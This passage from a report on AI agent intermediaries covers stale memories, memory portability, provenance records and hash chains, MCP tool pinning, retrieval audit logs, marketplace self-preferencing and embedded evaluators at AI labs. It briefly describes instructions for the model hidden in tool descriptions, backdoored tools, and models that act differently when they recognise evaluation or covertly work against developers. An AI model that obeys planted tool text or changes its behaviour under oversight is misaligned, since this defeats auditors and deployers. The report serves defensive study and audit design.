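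Putting the newest of the top results first raised the share of searches with a current fact on top from 46% to 93%. But the old version usually remained among the five results the model read. Without dates, this reordering lowered one model's accuracy from 56% to 33% and raised the other's from 61% to 68%. When Murshed showed the year beside each fact, both models answered correctly about 95% of the time. Inserting both spending limits with their dates could therefore work well for the manufacturer, provided the dates are right.

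Overwriting the old fact worked about as well, even without dates. But the service must recognise that two entries concern the same thing, and a mistake can erase a valid rule. When Murshed had a smaller model edit the store, it sometimes deleted facts about people and organisations that the new information didn't mention.

Changes are harder to catch when nobody states them outright. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies that an earlier memory no longer holds, such as when a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg. The best existing model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55% of the questions correctly. On the simpler scenarios, it recognised an outdated fact 92% of the time when asked about it directly, but challenged a question that assumed the old fact only 30% of the time. The agent might therefore agree when a buyer writes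 "this is under the €10,000 limit, so please order it", even if the new rule is in its context.

The memory service can fail in the same way. When new evidence reached LightMem, the best existing service in the test, it found the matching old entry 60.5% of the time but classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

Checking the text of the rules would miss some faults, because a service may also record which entries are in force, and that record can be wrong. In *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered this kind of status information in 2,080 test pairs but not the stored text. In 96% of the pairs, this changed which records the model would receive. A version history showing that the €5,000 rule replaced the €10,000 one would let a host catch the outdated limit, and hash-chaining that history would reveal any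 later tampering.

### Moving memories between services

A deployer unhappy with its memory service may still hesitate to leave, because the agent would lose the context it has accumulated. Moure and colleagues argue that this gives established companies a growing advantage, because more use produces more context, which improves the product and attracts more use. When they wrote in August 2025, OpenAI did not let outside developers read a user's ChatGPT memories, even with the user's consent.

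One proposal would let users move their conversation history and memories between services. An assistant could offer its memories to other applications through MCP, or several assistants could share a store that the user chooses. The largest platforms and model developers would have to give accredited developers free access to this data, with the user's permission. The data would include conclusions a service has drawn about the user, which European portability rights typically leave out.

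Moure and colleagues use open banking as their model. The EU's payment services directive, PSD2, requires banks to give licensed companies free, real-time access to customers' account data and payment functions. In the United States, banks and financial technology firms developed a voluntary standard called FDX, which covers data but not payments. It had 114 million customer connections. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, objected that intermediaries create security risks and strain banks' systems. Moure and colleagues reply that accreditation, limits on the number of requests and clear liability rules can deal with such problems.

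As the brief acknowledges, memories are harder to standardise than bank transactions. They can also reveal more. New America describes an agent that remembers a user's search for a physical therapist and later uses it, unprompted, during an application for disability accommodations. The user may have agreed to each connection without expecting the agent to combine information in that way. New America also warns that a weakness in one service can expose memories from others, and that users often have to give an agent either sweeping access or none. Moure and colleagues would add rules that keep intimate conversations away from advertisers, let users edit or erase memories, and turn off long-term memory by default for sensitive questions.

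These safeguards protect the user more than the people and firms the memories describe. If the manufacturer moved its agent's memory to a new service, the note about Aldway's late delivery would move with it, and Aldway would have no say. A separate question, which credit reporting has faced for decades, is whether Aldway or anyone else could demand a correction.

Portability could also spread errors. If a service exports only its summaries, the new service receives them without the details they left out, including sources and dates. Exporting the original conversations would let the new service rebuild the memories from better evidence, but would also hand over far more private material.

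## Recording what an agent was shown and where it came from

A deployer needs a record of what its agent read to correct a bad memory or find out when a tool's description changed. A provenance record covers where a piece of context came from, which version it was, and who supplied and approved it. Marchal and colleagues include technical provenance systems among the supports that trustworthy AI agents need.

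Such a record can contain the answers to up to five questions. The table applies these questions to the passage in the pump manufacturer's purchasing policy that requires a credit check on every new supplier.

| Question | Answer for the policy passage | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied it? | The finance department | A digital signature |
| Which version is it? | Version 2 | A version number and a hash |
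| Has anyone altered it since? | No | A hash chain |
| Who approved it for agents to use? | The head of purchasing | A signed approval |
| What else could the service have shown? | A fourth passage, on contested court records | A log of the candidate set |

Most existing tools deal with supply, versions, alteration and approval. Few can show what a service left out, which was the problem in the foundry case.

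In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published PROV, a general vocabulary for provenance records. It sorts things into entities, activities and agents. The note about Aldway's late delivery is an entity, and the session in which a model wrote it is an activity. An agent in PROV is any person, organisation or program that bears responsibility, so the buyer who ran the session counts as one. PROV also names the links between them. "wasDerivedFrom" could connect the note to the email behind it, and "wasAttributedTo" could connect that email to a rival foundry. A shared vocabulary would help a deployer move its memories to a new service without losing their sources, but it can't show whether people filled in the records honestly.

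### Hashes, signatures and chains

The digests in the draft AI Catalog standard, also called hashes, come from a program called a hash function. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters, and changing one comma in a file gives a completely different hash. Researchers have published no practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash is strong evidence that two files are identical.

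A digital signature adds the identity of the signer. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer's software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. The check fails if the file has changed since it was signed. It identifies the signer only if the checker knows from a separate source whose public key it is.

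A hash chain protects a whole history. Each version's hash covers the hash of the version before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ content_i ‖ author_i ‖ time_i)

H is the hash function, ‖ joins pieces of text end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the manufacturer's spending rules have three versions, and someone later changes the limit in version 2 from €5,000 to €8,000. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

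| Version | Content | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent may spend up to €10,000 | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2 | The limit falls to €5,000 (now altered to €8,000) | c27e | 81d0 |
| 3 | Contested suppliers go to a human reviewer | 5b14 | e6a3 |

The earliest mismatch shows where the change happened. Nobody changed version 3, but its hash no longer matches because that hash depends on the hash of version 2. Changing an author's name or a date would have the same effect. The chain can't show that a date was right when someone first recorded it.

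Anyone who controls the storage can also replace c27e with 81d0 and 5b14 with e6a3. The altered chain is then consistent, so only someone who kept a copy of 5b14 elsewhere can detect the change.

### Public logs

Web browsers had a similar problem with certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website. Many companies, called certificate authorities, can issue one for almost any site. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and others. The signatures were valid, so browsers accepted them.

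Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google proposed in response to such cases, makes false certificates visible. Authorities submit certificates to public logs, whose operators may add entries but not change or remove them. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates that lack evidence of logging. A site's owner can watch the logs for certificates it never requested.

To make this checkable, the log's operator builds a Merkle tree by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains, called the root. Proving that one certificate is among a billion takes only about 30 hashes, because each level of the tree doubles the number of entries it covers. The operator can also prove that today's log extends yesterday's, so no entries have been removed. An operator could still show different logs to different people, so watchers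 need to compare roots.

The same design would suit tool registries. Providers would sign their listings and the registry would log them. Anyone could then see whether a description had changed after a review, and a provider could spot a listing that used its name.

### Signing and pinning a tool's description

*ETDI* (2025) proposed that providers sign a versioned definition of each tool, including the permissions it needs. Any change would require a new version and fresh approval from the user. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes the registry's part in this scheme, which is to store providers' public keys, the signed definitions and a log of changes.

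*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) sets out the steps in more detail. Sharif's company works on AI security, and the proposal is not part of the MCP standard.

1. The provider signs the tool's name, description and inputs, and can also name the web address that should serve it.
2. When a host first connects, it checks the signature and stores the definition's hash. Storing it is called pinning.
3. At each later connection, the host compares the new hash with the pinned one.
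4. If they differ, the host alerts the user or refuses the tool, depending on its settings.

The hash must cover the description because an attacker can put instructions for the model there. Both sides must also write the definition in the same standard form before hashing it. Sharif gives the example of the number 1.0, which JavaScript writes as 1 and Python writes as 1.0, so the same content produces different hashes.

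Pinning would close the gap Li and Gao found, where hosts fetched new descriptions without checking them. But if the description was already misleading at the first connection, the host pins the misleading version. The hash also doesn't cover the code behind the tool. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, includes cases in which a provider adds a backdoor without changing the tool's interface. Sharif's draft also needs revision because it sets up its security features during MCP's opening handshake, which the protocol dropped a month before the draft's date.

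Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* describes a way to check the code as well. Listings in Stacklok's registry can state which code repository and build process a server must come from, and its client program can refuse to run anything else. This works for software the deployer runs itself, but a deployer can't inspect the code of a tool that runs on the provider's machines.

### What MCP and its registry record now

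Model Context Protocol (2026) does not list signed or pinned tool definitions among the changes in the protocol's July 2026 revision, but some of the changes would make pinning easier. Servers should now return their tools in a stable order, and the list no longer varies between connections, so two customers could compare hashes. New tracing conventions help a deployer follow a request through several systems. Hosts can also ask a server to notify them when its tools change, but they depend on that server to do so. In March 2026, *MCP-38* reported that MCP clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

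According to Model Context Protocol (2026), hosts may also keep a copy of a tool list for as long as the server permits. The server may have replaced a tool's description by the time the model reads the copy, so the host's log should contain the version the model read.

The official MCP Registry has some features of an append-only log. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning Published MCP Servers* states that nobody can change a version's details after publication, and publishers can't currently delete a listing. But the operator enforces these rules, and an outsider would have to keep its own copies to detect a violation. The Registry is still in preview, and its operator warns that the data may be reset.

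Hashes are little used so far. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* requires a SHA-256 hash for one package format, MCPB. Clients check the hash before installing the package, but the Registry doesn't.

The largest gap is that the Registry's format has no place for tool definitions, which include the text a model uses to choose a tool. A provider can therefore rewrite this text without leaving any trace in the Registry. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded all 72,606 version records for the Registry's 21,643 servers in August 2026 and found no tool definitions in them.

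Kraishan could still compare the general descriptions, software packages and web addresses of the 8,900 servers with more than one version. At least one of these had changed for about 51% of the servers. About 41% had what Kraishan calls silent changes, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the description or destination changed. For most of these servers, the description changed. Another 370 servers, about 4%, kept their names but moved to a different host. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but neither the Registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

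Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security warning from Kraishan's scanner. Only 56% of a hand-checked sample of its warnings were real, and poor maintenance could explain both the changes and the warnings. The scanner found no hidden instructions in the tool descriptions it recovered from 4,238 code repositories, but it could have missed disguised ones.

Kraishan recommends that the Registry store tool definitions, that clients ask for consent again when a server moves, and that they pin addresses and packages in the meantime. The figures also suggest that pinning could produce frequent alerts, since the median time to the first change was less than a day among servers that changed at all. If every harmless edit triggers an alert, users may learn to approve them all. A host could send fewer alerts by reporting only changes to certain fields, but it would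 then have to decide which edits to a description matter.

Few defences exist at this level so far. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) mapped existing protections for MCP and found that most focus on individual tools, while registries, hosts and network connections are less protected.

### ContextNest

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) applies these techniques to a company's own documents. Sulpovar has a financial interest in PromptOwl, which develops the software and sells into the same market, so independent tests would be valuable. The other three authors declare no such interest.

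The paper defines governed context by six properties:

- Provenance: every item arrives with its author and the times of its creation and last edit.
- Version identity: each document's versions form a numbered sequence, and every access record points to exactly one of them.
- Integrity: a check fails if anyone has altered a version since publication.
- Deterministic selection: the same request, at the same point in the history, always selects the same documents.
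- Traceability: the log identifies the exact versions that informed each answer.
- Temporal consistency: the system can rebuild the set of documents that was current at any earlier point.

ContextNest keeps a hash chain for each document. It also saves a checkpoint whenever someone publishes a document, listing every published document with its version and hash. Agents receive only published versions. In the stricter of two modes, nobody can approve their own work, but the default mode approves new documents automatically.

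Each time an agent reads a document, ContextNest adds an entry to its audit trace with the document's address, version, author, last edit, time of access and current checkpoint. For live data from an outside tool, the entry also includes the tools called, the server and a hash of the result. With this trace, the manufacturer could have established that its agent approved the €7,400 order under the old €10,000 limit. ContextNest would also have kept the old rule from the agent if someone had published the new rule as the next version of the same document. But the manufacturer added the new rule as a separate document, so both rules would have stayed in force.

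To test the system, Sulpovar and colleagues wrote outdated versions of six documents, each contradicting the current version on five facts, and asked 30 questions about those facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers.

| How the system found documents | Correct answers | Average input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| ContextNest, selecting by tags | 97% | 215 |
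| Keyword search, old versions included | 93% | 655 |
| Keyword search, old versions removed | 90% | 725 |

ContextNest used about a third as many input tokens (words or parts of words), but the differences in accuracy were one or two questions out of 30. Removing the old versions didn't improve keyword search's accuracy, so they can't explain most of its errors. One error did come from an old version, when the model confidently described a retired format for error messages. In another case, keyword search failed to find the document on serious incidents, while ContextNest's tags led straight to it. The test therefore partly compares labelled documents with unlabelled ones. In a smaller trial with no outdated documents, keyword search answered nine of ten questions correctly and ContextNest eight.

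A second experiment tested whether the same query always returns the same documents. The researchers ran 50 queries 20 times each on 1,060 synthetic documents, retrieving three documents by keyword or embedding search and one by tags. They measured the overlap between two result sets, A and B, as

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of three that share two documents have an overlap of 2/4, or 0.5. Tags and keyword search returned identical sets every time. The embedding index returned differing sets for 40 of the 50 queries, with a mean overlap of 0.611 and a low of 0.210 for one query.

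The 80% figure is the share of queries whose results varied at least once in 20 runs. The researchers rebuilt the index several times with the documents in a different order, and used a setting that makes searches fast but less thorough. The result is therefore weak evidence about an index that nobody rebuilds. But commercial services update their indexes, so an auditor can't rely on repeating a search months later to find out what an agent received.

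### What a complete record can still hide

Like the Registry's ownership checks, a signature shows where a text came from, not whether it is true. Any host that pinned the credit-check tool's listing would preserve its promise of "complete risk coverage" even if it were false. Approval has a similar limit, since ContextNest does not protect against a reviewer who approves misinformation.

Even a perfect log of what an agent read doesn't show what the service left out. ContextNest partly solves this for a company's own documents. A checkpoint lists everything the company had published, and selection by tags always gives the same result, so an auditor can repeat the selection and see what it excluded. An auditor could have found the fourth passage of the purchasing policy this way if the company had published each passage as a separate document. When ContextNest passes a query to an outside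 search engine, however, it records only the documents that came back, so the trace would not include the notice that the court had dismissed the claim against Aldway.

### A minimal log entry

Only the retrieval service can record the pages it didn't return. An entry needs at least seven fields to show that a page was left out. They are shown here with invented values for the foundry case.

| Field | Example | What an auditor could check |
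|---|---|---|
| Query | "Aldway Castings late delivery lawsuit" | How the agent's wording affected the search |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:02 | Which pages existed by then |
| Index version | A hash of the index and ranking program | Whether the service held the dismissal notice |
| Candidate set, or a commitment to it | 60 pages, including the notice | Whether the notice matched the query |
| Scores | Lawsuit report 0.81, fifth result 0.66, notice 0.58 | Whether the order followed the scores |
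| Payments | None | Whether anyone paid for a place |
| Results returned | Five pages, with their snippets | What the agent received |

In this example the service applied its usual rule, and the notice scored too low to be shown. If the notice had scored 0.70, the auditor could ask why the service showed a page with 0.66 instead. Ranking pages correctly by score doesn't prove that the scores are fair, because an operator can push a page down the ranking by lowering its authority rating long before anyone searches. To detect that, the auditor would have to examine how the service calculates scores.

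A commitment is a sealed version of the candidate set:

c = H(candidate set ‖ r)

Here r is a long random number that the service keeps secret. At the time of the search, the service gives the customer a signed copy of c. If a dispute arises, the service gives an auditor the candidate set and r, and the auditor recomputes c. The service can't substitute a different set after a complaint, because its hash would not match c.

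The service could still leave a page out of the set before sealing it. An index like Brave's, with 40 billion pages, is too large to list in each log entry, so a practical entry would list the pages that passed the first round of matching. To cover the rest, the service could build a Merkle tree over the whole index and put its root in the entry. If it sorts the pages by address first, it can also prove that a page was absent by revealing the two neighbouring addresses between which the page's address would fall. The log can't show why a page was never in the index.

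### Cost, trade secrets, privacy and spam

The storage needed depends on how many candidates the service records. Suppose each takes 40 bytes, enough for a hash of the page and a score. At 60 candidates per search, a billion searches take 2.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. At 10,000 candidates per search, they take 400 terabytes. Old copies of the pages need more space, but a service can reduce this by storing only the differences between versions, as ContextNest mostly does. Commitments reduce what the service has to publish, but it must still keep the data they commit to in case someone disputes a result.

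Logging only a random sample of searches reduces the cost. If a service distorts 1% of its searches, an auditor who can recognise the distortion has a 95% chance of finding at least one case among 300 random searches, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. Sampling is much less likely to catch distortion that affects a small firm. If agents search for Aldway 20 times a year and the service logs one search in a thousand, the log has only about a 2% chance of including any of those searches. A service could instead seal a commitment for every search and open only a sample and the disputed cases. The auditor should choose the sample after the service has sealed the entries, so that the service can't behave well only on the searches it knows will be checked.

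Services may object that their indexes and ranking methods are trade secrets. They could open the commitments only to auditors, or use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that publishes a commitment to each version of its index and produces a proof only when a customer challenges a result. The paper notes that a service might otherwise hide unfavourable items about a sponsor or answer from an outdated index.

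Such proofs are becoming fast. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) proved a search of one million items in 0.8 seconds, and the customer's computer checked the proof in 40 milliseconds. For 100 million items, producing the proof took 2.0 seconds. Brave's index is still 400 times larger than that, and a web search combines many more signals than the vector comparison that Atlas proves.

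The proofs also show less than the log entry would. They establish that the service ran the agreed search on the index it committed to, but not that the index was complete. A service that removed the dismissal notice before making its commitment could still produce a valid proof. A service could also refuse to produce a proof, or give different customers different commitments. Qiu and colleagues rely on signed bulletins or public logs to establish which commitment is current.

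Privacy is harder to protect. Queries can reveal a company's plans or a person's illness, and a log would preserve them. The service can hash each query together with a secret random number, as in the commitment. Without that number, anyone could hash a list of likely queries and look for a match. Once the service no longer needs an entry, it can delete the text and the random number but keep the hash, so the rest of the chain remains verifiable.

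ContextNest's design for live data similarly deletes the content and keeps its hash. By default, it deletes the content after 30 days unless someone decides to keep it, but Sulpovar and colleagues illustrate the design's value with an audit six months later. By then, the auditor might have only the hash. A shorter retention period protects the people in the log, but it also gives a firm like Aldway less time to discover that something went wrong or to use the log as evidence in court.

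Public scores would help spammers, who could edit a page, watch its score and keep whatever raised it. Sealed commitments prevent this as long as auditors don't leak the contents. Some services already accept part of the risk. DeepSeek, for example, gives every developer a score and an authority tier for each result. A service could publish a list of who paid for a place even if it kept everything else sealed, because spammers would learn little from it about how to earn one.

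## How an intermediary can be audited, and by whom

A log of what a retrieval service left out is only useful if someone checks it. In an audit, someone outside the team running a service systematically checks how it selects, orders and presents what agents get. Auditors who can't see the logs have to draw conclusions from what the service returns.

### Five methods

| Method | What it needs | What it can show | How it fails |
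|---|---|---|---|
| Paired tests from outside | An account and requests to run twice | That changing one thing changes the result | The auditor can't vary what only the operator controls |
| The same queries on several services | An account with each service | Where one service's results differ from the others' | No service is a neutral standard, and all may share an error |
| Donated user records | Volunteers, and a way to protect their data | What ordinary users received | Donors may be unusual, and the records omit what the service left out |
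| Planted listings or pages | Test material that the service accepts | How the service treats an item the auditor fully understands | New items have no reputation, and they may mislead real users |
| Inspection of logs and code | Permission or legal power | Why a result came out as it did, including payments and omissions | The company controls access, and may run a different program from the one it shows |

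Planted pages have revealed things that companies had not announced. An invented word on Iyer's page suggested that ChatGPT was using Google's results, and a changing code on RESONEO's page showed that ChatGPT passes stored copies of pages from one user to another. An auditor of a tool marketplace could list two identical tools under different publishers' names and compare their rankings. But a marketplace that ranks by popularity would put both near the bottom, so the test would show only how it treats newcomers. The tools would also have to work, because a real agent might call one.

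Auditors can combine methods. Amani and colleagues collected donated conversations and also sent one set of prompts to four companies' models through developer interfaces, the easiest way to run thousands of requests. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several search queries at once, but through the developer interfaces only OpenAI's model did. An auditor who tests only the developer interface may therefore miss how the consumer product searches.

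The shared prompts were also simpler than ordinary ones, since they contained only the first message of a conversation and no personal information. The donated records are more realistic, but the researchers can't release them. They published their code with mock data instead, so other researchers can check the method but not the results.

Comparing services can't show which one is at fault. Reddit is absent from Claude's search results but prominent elsewhere, which could reflect a bias in Claude's supplier or in the others. To find out why a page is missing, an auditor usually has to look inside the service.

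### Does a marketplace favour its owner's tools?

Suppose a company runs a tool marketplace and also sells a currency converter there, and a rival sells one that is just as good. An auditor wants to know whether the marketplace favours the company's own converter.

The auditor first needs requests that both tools can satisfy, because favouritism is easiest to see when nothing else decides the choice. The auditor should run both tools to confirm that they give correct answers at similar speed and cost. In Wang's experiments, GPT-5.4-nano's preference for the first tool was weaker with equivalent listings (47 percentage points) than with identical ones, and it disappeared when only one tool covered the right country or language. A test with equally good tools will therefore often overstate the effect on ordinary requests.

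The auditor then records how often the live marketplace lists its owner's tool first. To find out how much this matters, the auditor copies the two listings and shows them to an agent in four versions, swapping the tools' order and company names. In these invented results, the tools are A and B.

| Tool in first place | Tool under the owner's name | Agent picks A |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 90% |
| A | B | 84% |
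| B | A | 20% |
| B | B | 16% |

A is picked 55% of the time on average under the owner's name and 50% under the rival's, so the name adds 5 points. It is picked 87% of the time on average in first place and 18% in second, so going first adds 69 points. Averaging over both orders keeps the large effect of position from distorting the small effect of the name. Testing only one order is risky because the direction of the bias can change. In one of Wang's conditions, where the praised tool's numeric limit was too small, Nano picked the second tool more often by 71 points.

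Now suppose the live marketplace lists its owner's tool first 80% of the time. The tool's share of requests would be

0.8 × 87% + 0.2 × 18% = 73%

If the order were random and the names stayed the same, the owner's share would be 52.5%. Nearly all of its advantage would come from the order, and an auditor who tested only the names would miss it.

This still doesn't prove that the marketplace is unfair, since its owner's tool may rank first because it has more users. An outsider can't reassign a tool's ownership in a live marketplace, but an inspector with inside access could run the ranking program on a copy of its data with the two tools' owners swapped. If the tool now labelled as the marketplace owner's moves to first place, the program favours the owner. Even if it doesn't, the program could still favour the owner indirectly, for example through a bonus for tools hosted on the owner's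 servers, so the inspector would have to swap such features too.

### How many trials an audit needs

A small difference between two pick rates may be chance. To tell a rate of 50% from one of 55%, an auditor can calculate the number of trials needed in each arm, meaning each version of the test:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.8416 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.50, p₂ is 0.55 and p̄ is their average, 0.525. The value 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 0.8416 is for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is about 1,565 trials per arm, or 3,130 in all. Telling 50% from 52.5% would take about four times as many.

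Wang used 20 variants of the request in each subject area and allowed for the differences between them when calculating the uncertainty. Running one request 1,565 times would mainly show how the agent handles that request. Cost can still limit an audit. Wang could afford praise tests on GPT-5.4-mini in only three of the eleven main subject areas.

Repeating some identical requests lets an auditor measure the noise floor, the amount of change that occurs when the auditor changes nothing. The ContextNest experiment with repeated queries found that search results can vary a lot on their own. Suppose the agent changes its choice in 10% of identical pairs, 5% in each direction. When the auditor swaps the companies' names, the agent changes its choice in 15% of pairs, 10% towards the owner's tool and 5% away from it. Only 5% of choices changed because of the name, so an auditor who reported 15%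 would overstate its effect threefold.

Pairing can also reduce the number of trials. If the auditor runs each request under both names, with everything else the same, differences between requests largely cancel out. Only the pairs in which the choice changed carry information about the name. With b as the share that moved towards the owner's tool and c as the share that moved away, the number of pairs needed is

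n = [1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.8416 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² ÷ (b − c)²

With b = 0.10 and c = 0.05, this gives 469 pairs, or 938 trials instead of 3,130. The reduction depends on the agent being fairly consistent. If its two choices in each pair were unrelated, pairing would save almost no trials.

An auditor who tests many categories of tool also has to allow for false alarms. If 20 categories are tested and none has any favouritism, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold for each category to 0.25%. The paired test then needs about 890 pairs per category instead of 469. Such corrections can change the findings. Two of the four kinds of praise that Wang tested on nano, expert approval and promised outcomes, had no significant effect after a correction for five tests.

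### When a service recognises the auditor

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. During a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

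An intermediary could easily recognise an auditor. A new account with no history that sends hundreds of similar requests, many differing only in the order of two tools, doesn't look like an ordinary customer. An operator that favours its own tools could stop doing so for such accounts.

A service can also treat auditors differently by accident. A fraud filter may block their accounts, or a cache may return a stored answer to a repeated request. The cache would make the noise floor look lower than it is for ordinary customers.

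To check whether a service treats auditors differently from ordinary users, an auditor can send the same requests from audit accounts and volunteers' ordinary accounts at about the same time. If the service owner's tool comes first in 50% of the audit accounts' lists and 80% of the volunteers' lists, about 39 independent requests from each group would usually reveal the difference. The accounts need to match in other ways, since free and paying ChatGPT users can get results from different indexes. Disguised accounts may also break the service's terms of use. Sealed logs of real customers' searches avoid both problems.

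The agent's model can also complicate an audit. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports earlier work with OpenAI showing that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behavior. If an agent behaves differently because a request looks like a test, an auditor could mistake the change for an effect of the marketplace.

### Who audits now

Registries and marketplaces do some checking themselves, but only of the tools. An operator has little reason to publish evidence that it favours its own products.

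Security firms also scan tools for malware and exploitable flaws. Their scanners may catch a dangerous tool, but they don't test whether a safe one ranks unfairly low. Manual checks by Li and Gao and by Kraishan showed that the scanners' warnings vary in reliability.

Most of the public evidence about selection comes from academics and consultancies such as RESONEO. Their studies are usually snapshots. A company can also make some measurements hard to repeat, as OpenAI did when it removed the supplier labels from ChatGPT's data.

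Deployers are in a better position, because they have real traffic and can refuse to renew a contract. Before buying, they often ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the supplier's controls in areas such as security and confidentiality. A search service could pass that examination and still rank Aldway's dismissal notice ninth for no good reason. A deployer could instead run paired tests during a trial period and include in the contract a right to open disputed log entries.

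### Audits and researcher access under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires outside audits of some services that rank information. It places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". Article 37 requires their providers to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the provider has met its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess risks to society, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

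The companies published the first round of reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did most of the audits, and several platforms received negative opinions. Failing a single duty is enough for a negative overall opinion, so the opinion doesn't show whether a failure was minor or serious. A company has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations and must give reasons for any it rejects.

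Article 40 separately lets researchers who pass a regulator's vetting request internal data from a very large service to study systemic risks in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. This option opened in October 2025. The Act also gives qualifying researchers access to public data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

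By the end of 2025, the Commission had not designated any AI assistant in its own right. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 120 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025. That is far above the threshold, but the duties begin only after designation. Google Search and Bing have been designated since 2023.

The threshold is a poor fit for intermediaries that serve agents. A search service that sells only to developers may have few users of its own, even if assistants with hundreds of millions of users depend on it. The Act's focus on systemic risk also makes it harder to justify research on small firms. A researcher could probably justify a study of how AI search treats court records in general, but would have more difficulty justifying one about Aldway.

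### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. These programmes are the closest current example in AI of continuing inspection from inside a company.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was receiving "employee-like access". The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions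 in set categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, although METR is there by agreement and lacks those examiners' legal powers.

Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an audit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just information in set categories. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which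 lets readers see how much they have to take on trust.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on descriptions by OpenAI and the assessors, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of them.

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
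| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and later the systems that monitor models |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior |

These scopes cover models and their safeguards. OpenAI's first assessments "focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to models, alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents, but doesn't mention search suppliers or tool registries. Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture likewise covers testing models and their safeguards. An assessor could follow any of these scopes without examining why a search service returned the lawsuit report but left out the dismissal.

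The terms of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI offer lessons for anyone who wants to inspect an intermediary. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

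Critics wanted the assessors to have more access, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

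Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Under similar terms, an engineer at a marketplace might tell an auditor that the ranking program gives the owner's tools a bonus. If the marketplace didn't confirm this, the auditor would need to prove it another way, perhaps by swapping the tools' listed owners and rerunning the program.

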